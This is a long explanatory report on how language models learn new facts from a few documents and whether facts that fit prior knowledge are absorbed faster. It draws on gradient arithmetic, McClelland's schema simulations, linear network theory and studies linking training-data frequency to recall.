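# How language models take up new knowledge from a few documents, and whether ideas that fit what they already know are absorbed more readily

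## What it means for a model to learn a fact, and for a fact to fit

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. It learns facts from training on a very large body of text. Developers often train a finished model further to update it, add a specialist subject or change how it behaves, usually on far less text than before. The training text may include only a handful of documents about a new drug or a minor court case. Whether a handful is enough matters both to people who want to add knowledge to models and to people who worry about others doing so.

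Many people expect new ideas to be easier to learn when they fit an existing framework. Psychologists have a version of this idea for human memory, in which the framework is a schema, an organised body of knowledge where each item has a definite place. The expectation is hard to test in language models because "learn" can refer to at least four different outcomes and "fit" to at least five different properties.

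### One training step

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The numbers inside the model that determine the scores are called its parameters, and large models have billions or more.

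To produce text, a program picks a token, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or pick one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A one-word answer with a probability of 10% appears about one time in ten under sampling, but never under greedy decoding if another answer is more probable.

Training needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the correct next token. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss, also called surprisal, is zero if that probability was 1 and large if it was close to 0. The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The textbook's chapter *Logistic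 Regression* writes the rule as θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

For example, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, made up a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Cooled below −10 °C, Zorvathine melts", and the model is predicting the last word. To keep the sums short, suppose also that only four words are possible there, with the starting probabilities in the table, and that the step changes the scores directly, with a learning rate of 0.5. The gradient for each word's score is then the probability the model gave that word, minus one if the word is correct.

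| Next word | Probability before | Gradient | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| freezes | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| hardens | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| shrinks | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.075 | 0.16 |
| melts | 0.05 | −0.95 | +0.475 | 0.09 |

The loss falls from 3.0 to 2.4. One step has nearly doubled the probability of "melts", and greedy decoding would still give "freezes".

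Real training differs from the table in one way that matters a good deal here. A step changes parameters, and the model uses the same parameters for every other text, so a step on the Zorvathine sentence also shifts the scores after other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for this, which it takes from Ren and Sutherland. After one small step on an example x with answer y, the log probabilities that the model gives after a different prompt x′ change by roughly

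−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the error signal, shown in the gradient column of the table. A converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities. K connects the two prompts. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as the similarity of two inputs in the model's gradient space, which roughly means how much training on each would change the same parameters. In a simplified case where K is the single number 0.4, the score of "melts" after the other prompt would rise by 0.19 instead of 0.475. If K is near zero, that score barely changes.

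### The phases of training

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens. Developers usually follow it with instruction tuning, which applies the same loss to instructions paired with good responses, and then train the model on people's preferences between responses. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on new data. It is usually called continued pretraining when the new data is ordinary text and training carries on as if that text came at the end of the pretraining corpus.

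Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a common alternative that trains far fewer parameters. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model runs on W₀ + BA. The inner dimension shared by B and A is the rank, r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Many experiments on new facts use LoRA, and their results may not hold for full fine-tuning or pretraining because LoRA constrains how the weights can change.

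An exposure occurs each time a training step uses text that states a given fact. Training ten times on one document that states the fact gives ten exposures. Training once on each of ten such documents also gives ten, though these may word the fact in ten different ways.

### Four outcomes

In this report, "uptake" means a model's learning of new content. Its four aspects are speed, spread, use and retention, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

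Speed is the number of exposures it takes before the model recalls the fact. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained a model on medical terms and their catalogue codes (ataxia, for instance, is HP:0001251). They recorded the first epoch, or pass through the training set, after which greedy decoding gave the right code. Each epoch contained five differently worded prompts per term, so the model saw each fact five times per epoch. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, instead measured the gain from each exposure. They took the log probability of a fact's key phrase just before the exposure and subtracted it from the highest value in the next 50 steps. They included later steps because common training algorithms have momentum, which spreads the effect of each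 exposure over several steps.

Gain per exposure and first correct answer can rank the same facts in opposite orders. In the table, "melts" gains 0.62 in log probability but is still the least likely of the four words. The right word for a half-known fact might start at a probability of 0.40, with a rival at 0.45 and a third word at 0.15. The same step adds only 0.26 to its log probability, but that raises its probability to 0.52 and makes it the most likely word. A claim that models learn fitting facts "faster" therefore needs to specify the measure, since the strange fact was faster by gain per exposure and the half-known fact by first correct answer. *LMEnt* (2025) uses a third measure, which counts a fact as learned if the model gets at least one question about it right. It checks every 20,000 training steps, so it misses any fact the model learns and forgets between two checks.

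Spread is the effect of learning a fact on the model's other answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on short, odd texts, one of which ends by linking the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. They then gave the model openings unrelated to joy, such as one about the colour of sand, and compared the probability of "vermilion" before and after training. Their priming score measures how much more likely the newly learned word becomes in these unrelated contexts. It is the probability after training divided by the probability before, averaged over many such openings. Their memorisation score is the same ratio for the original sentence. A higher ratio doesn't always mean a larger change in what the model writes. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 scores 100, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 2 but changes far more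 of the model's output.

Spread is sometimes what experimenters hope to find. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) replaced the answers of an existing relation with arbitrary words, so that the answer for Paris, for example, became "crab". They trained models on some of the subjects and tested whether the models also answered "crab" for other subjects that had originally shared an answer with Paris.

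A model uses a fact when it draws conclusions from it rather than reciting it. O'Neill and colleagues wrote five kinds of question for each invented fact. Two test recall of the fact itself, in familiar or new wording. The other three require the model to act on the fact (how would one make solid Zorvathine liquid?), combine it with something else (would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen?) or explain how it departs from the ordinary case. Strict marking accepts only the conclusion the question calls for. Lenient marking also accepts a statement of the fact, so a model that answers the nitrogen question with "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes only under lenient marking. The difference between the two scores measures how often the model can state a fact but not apply it. O'Neill and colleagues also put the same questions to the untrained model, without the fact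 in the prompt to set a floor and with it to set a practical ceiling.

Retention is how much of a learned fact survives further training on other text. Chang and colleagues define it as a fraction:

(log probability after t further steps − log probability before any exposure) ÷ (peak log probability − log probability before any exposure)

If the log probability of a phrase rises from −6 to a peak of −2 and later falls to −5, a quarter of the gain is left. O'Neill and colleagues instead test retention by training the model on more invented facts and then asking the old questions again. Measured retention depends on the later text, which is more invented facts in their study and ordinary pretraining data in the other.

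Training on new facts may also damage the model's knowledge of old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates three groups of facts to test for this. Unknown facts in the training set measure new learning, known facts in the training set measure only whether the model has picked up the question format, and known facts left out of the training set measure what the training has damaged. That damage is both a form of spread from the new text and a failure of retention for the old facts.

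### Five senses of fit

In the simplest sense, a fact fits when its wording is predictable to the model. Sun and colleagues measured this before training by reading off the probability the model gave to the key word in its sentence. This measurement is exact and takes little compute, but the probability reflects several things at once. A true statement in odd phrasing scores low, and a popular falsehood can score high because it is repeated across the web.

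A model may also have partly stored a fact already. Latent knowledge is a fact that the model sometimes produces under repeated sampling but does not give as its top answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) treats a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, and sets out formal conditions under which a model holds a fact without showing it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a simpler test. They sampled 50 answers per term before training and credited the model with latent knowledge if at least one was right. The result depends partly on chance, since a model that gives the right answer 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing.

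A fact can also be new when the entity is familiar. Paris appears many times in the training data of every large model, but there was no reason for any of them to link it with "crab" the way Mehri and Schütze did. With Zorvathine, both the entity and the fact are new. Researchers usually estimate familiarity by counting how often a name occurs in a large body of text.

A fact can also fit by agreeing with the model's other knowledge. A metal that melts on cooling conflicts with the description of metals in any physics text, whereas a metal that melts at 900 °C conflicts with nothing, even if nobody has heard of it. This sense of fit is the closest of the five to the psychological idea, in which a claim is schema-consistent if the schema can take it in without changing or growing. It is also the hardest to measure, because agreement depends on many other facts and no single probability captures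 it.

Lastly, the new documents may agree with one another. Ten documents that all give −10 °C as Zorvathine's melting point form a coherent set, while ten that each give a different temperature do not, even though each document may conflict with ordinary physics to the same degree. Documents can also share a coherent false rule, such as swapping heating and cooling for every metal. This kind of agreement depends only on the documents, not on how well they match what the model already knows.

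Whether the sentence "Iron melts when cooled below −10 °C" fits what a model already knows depends on which sense of "fit" is meant. Iron is a familiar entity. The phrasing is plain, and most of the words are easy to predict until "cooled", where the model predicts "heated". The model is very unlikely to have the claim partly stored, and the claim contradicts much of what the model has learned about iron, heat and metals. Yet someone could write a hundred documents that all repeat the claim and are consistent with one another.

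In real data, the different senses of "fit" tend to occur together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of another. Much-discussed entities appear in more text, so models more often have facts about them partly stored and can more easily predict sentences about them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tried to separate these influences by including latent knowledge in one statistical model with three counts: how often a term appears in medical articles, how often its code does, and how many disease annotations it has. Experiments with invented facts avoid part of the problem because the experimenter decides how many exposures each fact gets. Any comparison between facts that fit and facts that don't must give both the same number of exposures, because otherwise the difference may only reflect repetition.

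The question of whether models absorb fitting ideas more readily therefore divides into twenty questions, one for each empty cell in the table below. For spread, we also need to specify whether a difference is a gain or a loss, because a learned fact should carry over to related cases but not leak into unrelated answers.

| Sense of fit | Speed | Spread | Use | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wording is predictable | | | | |
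| The fact is already partly stored | | | | |
| The entity is familiar | | | | |
| The claim agrees with the model's other knowledge | | | | |
| The new documents agree with one another | | | | |

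## Theory: why a network learns faster what matches its existing structure

An experiment on rats by Tse and colleagues (2007) supports the idea that a schema speeds up learning. In *Integration of new information in memory* (2020), McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen describe the experiment and use it to work out when a neural network can learn quickly.

On each trial, a rat ate a pellet of flavoured food in a start box and then searched an arena for more food of the same flavour. Each of six flavours had its own place in the arena, and the rats took several weeks to learn all six. The researchers then introduced two new flavours in a single session, hiding the food for each next to an old place. A day later, the rats dug in the right places. About two days after the session, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in half of the rats. Animals need this part of the brain to form new memories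 quickly. These rats still remembered the places for both the new and the old flavours, so the memories no longer depended on the hippocampus, but the rats could not learn places for any more flavours.

The rats' knowledge of the arena seems to have made the difference. Healthy rats that had to learn six new pairs in an unfamiliar arena were as slow as they had been the first time. In a control described in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013), healthy rats showed no improvement after one exposure to two new pairs in a new arena. But the new places in the main experiment were so close to old ones that a rat could have found the food by going to the old place. The rats may have learned only to link a new flavour to a place they already knew, which is an easy kind of learning.

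People show a similar effect with finger movements. In *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory*, Reverberi, Dolfen and colleagues (2026) taught 60 people a sequence of eight key presses, and the next day gave them a new sequence with two keys swapped. For half of them, six of the eight keys kept their old position in the order. The other half practised the same repeating cycle from a different starting key, so only one key kept its position. The first group performed better, even though both groups made the same movements in the same cycle.

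### Slow and fast learning in the brain

Tse and colleagues' rats seemed to have stored new knowledge in the neocortex within two days. This was a problem for complementary learning systems theory, a leading account of memory, which did not allow for the neocortex learning so fast. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) explains that the theory divides learning between two parts of the brain. The neocortex gradually builds up organised knowledge through small changes to the connections between its neurons, while the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences. The hippocampus later replays these experiences to the neocortex, interleaved (mixed) with older material. The brain needs both systems because large, quick changes to a network's connections can fit one new item but ruin the network's performance on others, a problem called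 catastrophic interference.

A language model's weights are more like the neocortex than the hippocampus, since pretraining changes them in small steps and interleaves a wide range of text. Fine-tuning on a few documents lacks this variety unless the developer mixes in other text, so it risks the interference that the theory describes.

### The cardinal, the trout and the penguin

McClelland tested whether the slow system could sometimes learn quickly by itself. He used a small neural network that Rumelhart had designed to store facts about living things. It covers eight items (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and four relations (is a, is, can and has). Given "canary" and "can", for example, it should turn on the outputs for grow, move, fly and sing. McClelland trained it for 1,000 epochs on all 32 combinations of item and relation.

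Each item has its own input unit, which connects to eight representation units. These feed 15 hidden units, which also receive the relation. The hidden units feed 36 outputs, and the network has about 800 connections in all. As it trains, it first separates plants from animals, then birds from fish, and later one bird from another. By the end it has a schema in the sense used here, because each item has a place in a hierarchy.

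McClelland then gave the network one new item at a time, using a spare input unit. He trained the network on two facts about each item, without mixing in any of the old examples.

| New item | Is a | Can |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | living thing, animal, bird | grow, move, fly |
| Trout | living thing, animal, fish | grow, move, swim |
| Penguin | living thing, animal, bird | grow, move, swim |

The cardinal and the trout fit existing places in the hierarchy, while the penguin combines the category of a bird with the abilities of a fish. McClelland found that the network learned the cardinal and the trout quickly, with little effect on its answers about the animals it had already learned. Learning the penguin took many more presentations and made those answers considerably worse. All three items had the same settings and number of exposures per epoch, so these don't explain the difference.

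The network also gave sensible answers about properties left out of the new training. McClelland and colleagues note that after the network learned what kind of thing a cardinal is and what a cardinal can do, it also gave birdlike answers to "is" and "has" questions about cardinals. When a new item fit its existing knowledge, the network learned the item faster, made more of the right generalizations from it, and lost less of what it already knew.

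There are two reasons for the difference. The first is that the error signals for the cardinal agree, whereas those for the penguin partly cancel. Training sends the error at the outputs backwards through the network, which determines how each earlier connection changes. Both facts about the cardinal push the connections from its input unit towards the representation of a bird. For the penguin, "is a bird" pushes its connections towards a bird and "can swim" pushes them towards a fish, so they settle slowly on something in between.

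McClelland measured how much the changes cancelled by dividing the net change in the connection weights by the sum of all the individual changes. If one step raises a weight by 0.3 and the next lowers it by 0.2, the net change is 0.1 out of a total of 0.5, so the ratio is 0.2. In a second simulation, the ratio was 0.93 when the new item was a cardinal or a trout, trained alongside two known animals, but only 0.27 for three invented items that mixed the properties of plants and animals. After five epochs, the average error on the most important outputs had fallen from 0.81 to 0.47 for the fitting items, but only from 0.86 to 0.83 for the mixtures.

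The second reason is that the network can learn a fitting item before the connections that item shares with others have changed much. Only the cardinal uses the connections from its input unit, so changing them cannot affect an answer about robins. Once they lead to the representation of a bird, the rest of the network already produces the right answers, and little error remains. The penguin's representation, halfway between bird and fish, partly activates "bird", "fish", "fly" and "swim". The network can correct this only by changing the shared connections, which also pushes it towards classifying fish as birds and birds as able to swim.

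McClelland checked this by freezing every connection except those from the new item's own input unit. After 20 epochs, every output for the trout was closer to the right value than the wrong one, and the results for the cardinal were similar. The network did not reach this point for the penguin even after 100 epochs.

As a further control, McClelland trained a fresh network, starting from random weights, on mutually consistent facts about the canary, the salmon and the sunfish. The connections into its representation layer barely changed in five epochs, because small random weights carry the error signal back only weakly. Agreement among the new examples was therefore not enough for fast learning at the start; the network also needed existing structure that could carry the signal.

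The cardinal is still a very easy case because its trained properties are identical to the robin's, so the network only has to treat a new input like an old one. McClelland suggested a harder test with four sets of items, in which items from set A always go with items from set B, and items from C with items from D. A new pairing of an A item with a B item would follow the general pattern without copying any particular pair, which is closer to what people usually mean when they say a new idea fits what someone already knows.

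### Learning one dimension at a time

Most new facts fit existing knowledge in some respects and not in others. To deal with these cases, McClelland and colleagues used a mathematical theory of learning that Saxe and colleagues developed for deep linear networks. Such a network has at least one hidden layer, but each unit outputs just a weighted sum of its inputs, which lets researchers solve for the whole course of learning.

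The theory starts from a table with a row for each item and a column for each property. Singular value decomposition splits the table into dimensions. Each dimension consists of a grouping of the items, a pattern of properties, and a singular value, which measures the dimension's strength.

| | Flies | Small | Fierce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hawk | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first dimension, with a strength of 1.73, gives both birds the average values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The second, with a strength of 1, holds the difference between them, adding 0, 0.5 and −0.5 for the sparrow and 0, −0.5 and 0.5 for the hawk. Adding the two dimensions gives back the original table. In McClelland and colleagues' larger table of eight plants and animals, the strongest dimensions hold the average animal and the average plant. Weaker ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers, and the weakest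 separate the two members of each of these groups.

The network learns each dimension along its own curve. Let s be the strength of a dimension in the training data and a its strength in the network's output so far. The curve that McClelland and colleagues give is the solution to this equation:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Here t is training time, and τ is a constant that gets smaller as the learning rate goes up. (s − a) is the remaining error. The extra factor of a comes from the network's two layers of weights, and it is why prior knowledge matters so much.

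The equation above can be derived from a single path through the network, with weight w₁ in the first layer and w₂ in the second. The strength of the path is a = w₁w₂. The gradient for each weight is the error, s − a, multiplied by the other weight, so w₁ changes at a rate of w₂(s − a)/τ and w₂ at a rate of w₁(s − a)/τ. The product a therefore changes at a rate of (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)/τ. If the two weights are equal, each square is a, which gives the equation above. When both weights are close to zero, both gradients are small and learning is very slow.

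Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, rearrange the solution to give the time it takes to get from a starting strength a₀ to a strength a:

t = (τ/2s) × ln[(s/a₀ − 1) ÷ (s/a − 1)]

The table below uses this formula to show how long the network takes to reach half strength in a dimension with s = 1. The last column gives the time for a network with a single layer of weights, where the factor of a disappears and the equation becomes τ da/dt = s − a.

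| Starting strength | Time with two layers | Time with one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.5τ | 0.69τ |
| 0.01 | 2.3τ | 0.68τ |
| 0.1 | 1.1τ | 0.59τ |

A head start of 0.1, a fifth of the way to half strength, cuts the learning time by about two-thirds in the two-layer network and by about 15% in the one-layer network. Existing knowledge helps much more in the deeper network because each layer depends on the other to learn.

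A network also learns a dimension faster when the dimension's strength in the data, s, is greater. If s is 2 instead of 1, a network that starts from 0.001 reaches half of the final strength in 1.9τ instead of 3.5τ. Patterns that many items share have larger values of s, which is why the network separates plants from animals before it separates a sparrow from a hawk.

Which dimension is learned faster depends on the measure, as with the token probabilities in the previous section. At a = 0.1 the strength grows 90 times as fast as at a = 0.001. But the logarithm of a grows at a rate of 2(s − a)/τ, which is slightly higher for the less familiar dimension. A study that measures learning by gains on a logarithmic scale could find no advantage for partly known material, or even a small disadvantage, in a network where that material reaches half strength three times as fast.

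### A new item that partly fits

McClelland and colleagues tested a mixed case by training a linear network on the eight plants and animals and then adding a sparrowhawk. It was a bird, small like the sparrow and fierce like the hawk, with one property that no other item had. Most of this information fits the existing dimensions for animals and birds, but the new combination of small and fierce and the unique property need a new dimension.

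When the researchers trained the network on the sparrowhawk alone, the squared error fell almost at once from 9 to about 2.5, a drop that would take only a handful of presentations at a moderate learning rate. At that point the network was treating the sparrowhawk as an average bird. The same thing happened when the researchers froze the output weights, and in that case the answers about other items did not change. Removing the remaining error required changing the shared output weights, which badly damaged the answers about the other two birds, damaged those about the fish less, and did not affect those about the plants.

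Interleaving fixed the damage, but slowly. When every epoch included all nine items, the network again learned the sparrowhawk's shared properties quickly. It began to learn the new dimension only later, and this took as long as it would have if the network had learned all nine items from scratch. So the network's knowledge of birds did not help it learn the sparrowhawk's other properties, those that did not follow from being a bird, any faster.

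Because the damage was confined to similar items, rehearsing everything may be wasteful. McClelland and colleagues tried a method they call similarity-weighted interleaved learning. In each epoch, they presented the sparrowhawk and the other two birds once each, the two fish at a fifth of the normal rate, and the plants not at all. This took 3.4 presentations per epoch instead of 9, and the results per epoch were almost identical to those of full interleaving. When they divided the 3.4 presentations into one for the sparrowhawk and 0.3 for each old item, the network learned the new dimension more slowly. For someone adding documents to a language model, this suggests mixing in related text rather than a random sample of old text. It may not always work, since the researchers did not find a similar advantage with some other datasets and network designs.

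### Structured data and transfer between tasks

Lampinen and Ganguli extended the theory to noisy data, where a network can learn accidental patterns as well as real ones. They generated training data with a simple "teacher" network, added noise, and worked out how a "student" network would learn from it. The real patterns formed a few strong dimensions and the noise formed many weak ones. The student learned the strong dimensions first, and its error on new examples rose later, when it began to fit the noise.

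This explains why networks tend to learn structured data faster than randomised data, which other researchers had already observed. Lampinen and Ganguli replaced the teacher's outputs with random numbers that had the same total variation, but spread thinly over many dimensions instead of concentrated in a few. Every dimension was weak, so the training error took longer to fall. Fit here means agreement among the training examples, because the student began with no knowledge of either dataset. Together with the results from McClelland's fresh network, this suggests that a network without any useful structure starts slowly on both consistent and random examples, but learns the consistent ones faster once learning is under way.

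Lampinen and Ganguli also asked when learning one task helps with another. They trained a student on two tasks with the same inputs but separate outputs, and compared its error on the first task with that of a student trained only on that task. The benefit depended on how strong the real pattern in each task was and how much the two tasks relied on the same input features, but not on the correct responses to those features.

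A related task helped most when the first task was hard to learn from its own data. In one case, the first task's pattern was so weak compared with the noise that a student could not learn it alone, but could learn it alongside a well-aligned task with a strong pattern. For a task with a moderately strong pattern, a well-aligned second task helped and a poorly aligned one did harm. A task with a very strong pattern gained almost nothing, and any effect was negative unless the alignment was nearly perfect. This is encouraging for learning from a handful of documents, which give little evidence for any one fact. However, the students learned both tasks at the same time, so the result does not directly show how earlier knowledge affects later learning.

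If transfer depends only on the relevant input features, a network could reuse its knowledge of a category to learn a new, false answer, as long as all members of the category share that answer. Mehri and Schütze test something close to this in language models by giving Paris and other places arbitrary new answers such as "crab".

### From small networks to language models

The networks in these studies are tiny, and none of them is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. There is some evidence that the results do not depend on the networks being linear. McClelland's original network was nonlinear, and Lampinen and Ganguli repeated their simulations in small nonlinear networks with one or three hidden layers. These networks also learned in stages before they began to overfit, and they showed similar patterns of transfer. But they began to fit noise earlier than the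 linear networks did, especially when they had more layers. Lampinen and Ganguli think this is probably because a nonlinear network can fit noise using strong dimensions it has already learned, which a linear network cannot do. McClelland and colleagues warn against assuming that their results carry over to deeper and more nonlinear networks.

In McClelland's simulation, each new animal had its own input unit, which is a large part of why the cardinal did so little harm. A language model has no such unit for a new entity and reads an unfamiliar name as tokens that also occur in other words. In the linear theory, when items have overlapping inputs, what the network learns about one carries over to the others. This helps if the items really are alike but causes trouble if similar inputs need different answers. Even an ordinary new fact could therefore do more damage in a language model than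 the cardinal did in the simulation.

It is also hard to predict which new facts will fit what a language model already knows. McClelland and colleagues could calculate the strength of every dimension because they had written the whole table of facts, but no such table exists for a language model. Without an independent measure of fit, someone could explain any result by saying that the facts learned quickly must have fitted and the others must not have. Tests for latent knowledge and measurements of surprisal could substitute for the starting strength a₀, though neither measures quite the same thing.

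With those reservations, the theory predicts that a language model will need fewer exposures to a fact it has partly stored before it gives that fact as its top answer. A model should also learn different parts of the same document at different speeds. After a little training on Zorvathine, the invented metal that melts when cooled, it should describe Zorvathine as an ordinary metal, and it might well answer that Zorvathine melts when heated. It should learn the unusual property later. An experimenter could therefore conclude that the model had learned the documents quickly or slowly, depending on whether the test asked if Zorvathine was a metal or what makes it melt.

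The theory also predicts that learning a surprising fact should do more damage to answers on related topics than to answers on unrelated ones. Training on Zorvathine should disturb answers about iron and tin more than answers about French history, and mixing in text about ordinary metals should prevent most of the harm. Sun and colleagues' priming tests challenge this prediction because they measure whether new text affects answers that have no obvious connection to it.

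In this theory, how easily a network learns a claim depends on whether the claim matches the structure it has already learned, regardless of whether the claim is true. If most drugs of a certain type cause drowsiness, a model should easily learn that a new drug of that type does too, even if that is false. A true report that the drug keeps people awake should be harder to learn, because it makes the drug an exception to its type, as the penguin is among birds.

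The predictions about retention are much weaker. These simulations measured how new training affected old knowledge, and did not test how well the new item survived later training on something else. A fact that fits might last longer, because later text will keep reinforcing the dimensions it relies on. But most facts include some detail that can't be inferred from other knowledge, such as a date, a name or the catalogue code for a disease. Knowing a lot about ataxia does not help anyone work out that its code is HP:0001251. If the theory holds for language models, fit should speed up learning of the predictable parts of a fact, and the model would have to learn the arbitrary parts by repetition.

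## Counting the training data: how recall rises with frequency

If models have to learn arbitrary details by repetition, they should recall a fact more reliably when more of their training text states it. Researchers can test this on existing models by counting how often a fact or topic appears in the training text and comparing the count with the models' answers. These studies cover real facts and some very large models. But the researchers don't control which facts are frequent, and frequent facts also tend to fit what a model already knows.

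### Documents that mention both Dante and Florence

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made one of the first comparisons of this kind for whole pretraining datasets. They used a program that matches names in text to entries in a database of people, places and things, and ran it on 2.1 terabytes of text. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

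Not all of these documents expose the model to the fact, because a text can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions. They found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" tested whether the documents caused the recall by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. The second training run left out every document that matched a sample of the questions, about 30% of the dataset. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents. On questions with few, both models did badly, so there was little accuracy to lose. The documents clearly matter, but removing them took out every statement of the fact, in every wording, along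 with much of the surrounding context, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these. The second model was also slightly worse overall because it trained on about 30% less data.

### One formula for model size and topic frequency

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and combines size and frequency in one formula. The team asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service scored how well each reference's title, authors, year and other details matched library records, and a language model scored its relevance. The team multiplied the two scores to measure quality, with a maximum of 1. Smith co-founded the checking service, so the other four authors compared it with human raters. The service agreed with the raters on 94% of ratings and never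 passed a made-up reference as real.

The researchers fitted their formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, all of them "dense", which means that they use every parameter for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

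OpenAlex lists about 1.22 million works on climate change, so for a model with 70 billion parameters, the sum in the brackets is 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34, which gives a quality of 0.58. For school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works, the sum for the same model is 2.73 + 0.69 − 5.19 = −1.77, which gives a quality of 0.15. The table shows the same calculation for two other model sizes.

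| Parameters | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, a model would need about 27 times as many parameters to do as well on the rare topic as on climate change. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is not one of the 16 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Based on its total size, the formula predicts that it would score 0.91 on climate change and 0.56 on the rare topic. Its actual scores were 0.90 and 0.43.

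The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds the other 18%. Much of the remaining 40% must come from differences in training. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, for example, are the same size but had average scores of 0.61 and 0.45.

The formula's shape comes from an idea about how networks store facts. Suppose a network stores each fact as a direction in a space with N dimensions. If it has more facts than dimensions, the directions must overlap, and for random directions the typical overlap is about 1/√N, or 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions. The network can recall a fact only if the fact's signal, which gets stronger with repetition, stands out from the noise caused by this overlap. Recall therefore depends on the ratio of signal to noise, and the logarithm of that ratio is the sum of a frequency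 term and a size term. Smith and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the formula, not a derivation, and other curves might fit their data as well.

A bigger problem is that S is only a stand-in for frequency, since the researchers had no access to any of the models' training data, and it also reflects how many different papers a model could name. If a model remembered 1% of the papers on every topic, it would know about 12,000 on climate change and could easily list ten, but it would probably know none of the 32 on rural school dropout. Its score would rise with S even if repetition had no effect on how well it remembered any single paper.

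A second test looked at individual papers. If repetition matters, small models should recall only the most famous papers, and larger models should recall some obscure ones too. Among correct references, the median number of citations was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B version. This supports the idea that repetition helps, but each median covers all 24 topics, so some of the fall may come from larger models doing better on narrow topics, where papers have fewer citations. Eight of the nine political science references from the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B were to one well-known book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication.

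### Rare facts learned and frequent facts forgotten

*LMEnt* makes it possible to track when a model learns a fact and whether it later loses it, which a count for a finished model doesn't show. It provides twelve models and a copy of English Wikipedia with about 400 million labelled mentions of people, places and things.

Making the labels is harder than searching for names. In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team" all refer to his team, but a later "Buffalo" refers to the city. Hyperlinks identify some mentions. One program uses context to identify other names, and another works out which pronouns and descriptions refer to the same thing. Each label includes the item's identification number in a public database, so the researchers can find every chunk of text that mentions both the subject and the answer of a question, along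 with the training step that used it. In their tests, more than 97% of the chunks they retrieved were about the right item, compared with as few as 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included alternative names.

The researchers then divided the training of a model with 1 billion parameters into intervals of 20,000 steps. For each interval, they grouped facts by how many chunks mentioned both the subject and the answer, and checked which ones the model could answer before and after. The shares of facts learned and forgotten both increased with frequency. The model learned 8% of the facts with 1 to 10 chunks and forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000.

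The forgetting rate is a percentage of all the facts that appeared in the interval, but a model can only forget facts it knew at the start. A higher rate for frequent facts therefore doesn't show that they are more fragile. If a model knows 60 of 100 frequent facts and forgets 5, its forgetting rate is 5%, and it loses a twelfth of what it knew. If it knows 6 of 100 rare facts and forgets 2, the rate is only 2%, but it loses a third of what it knew.

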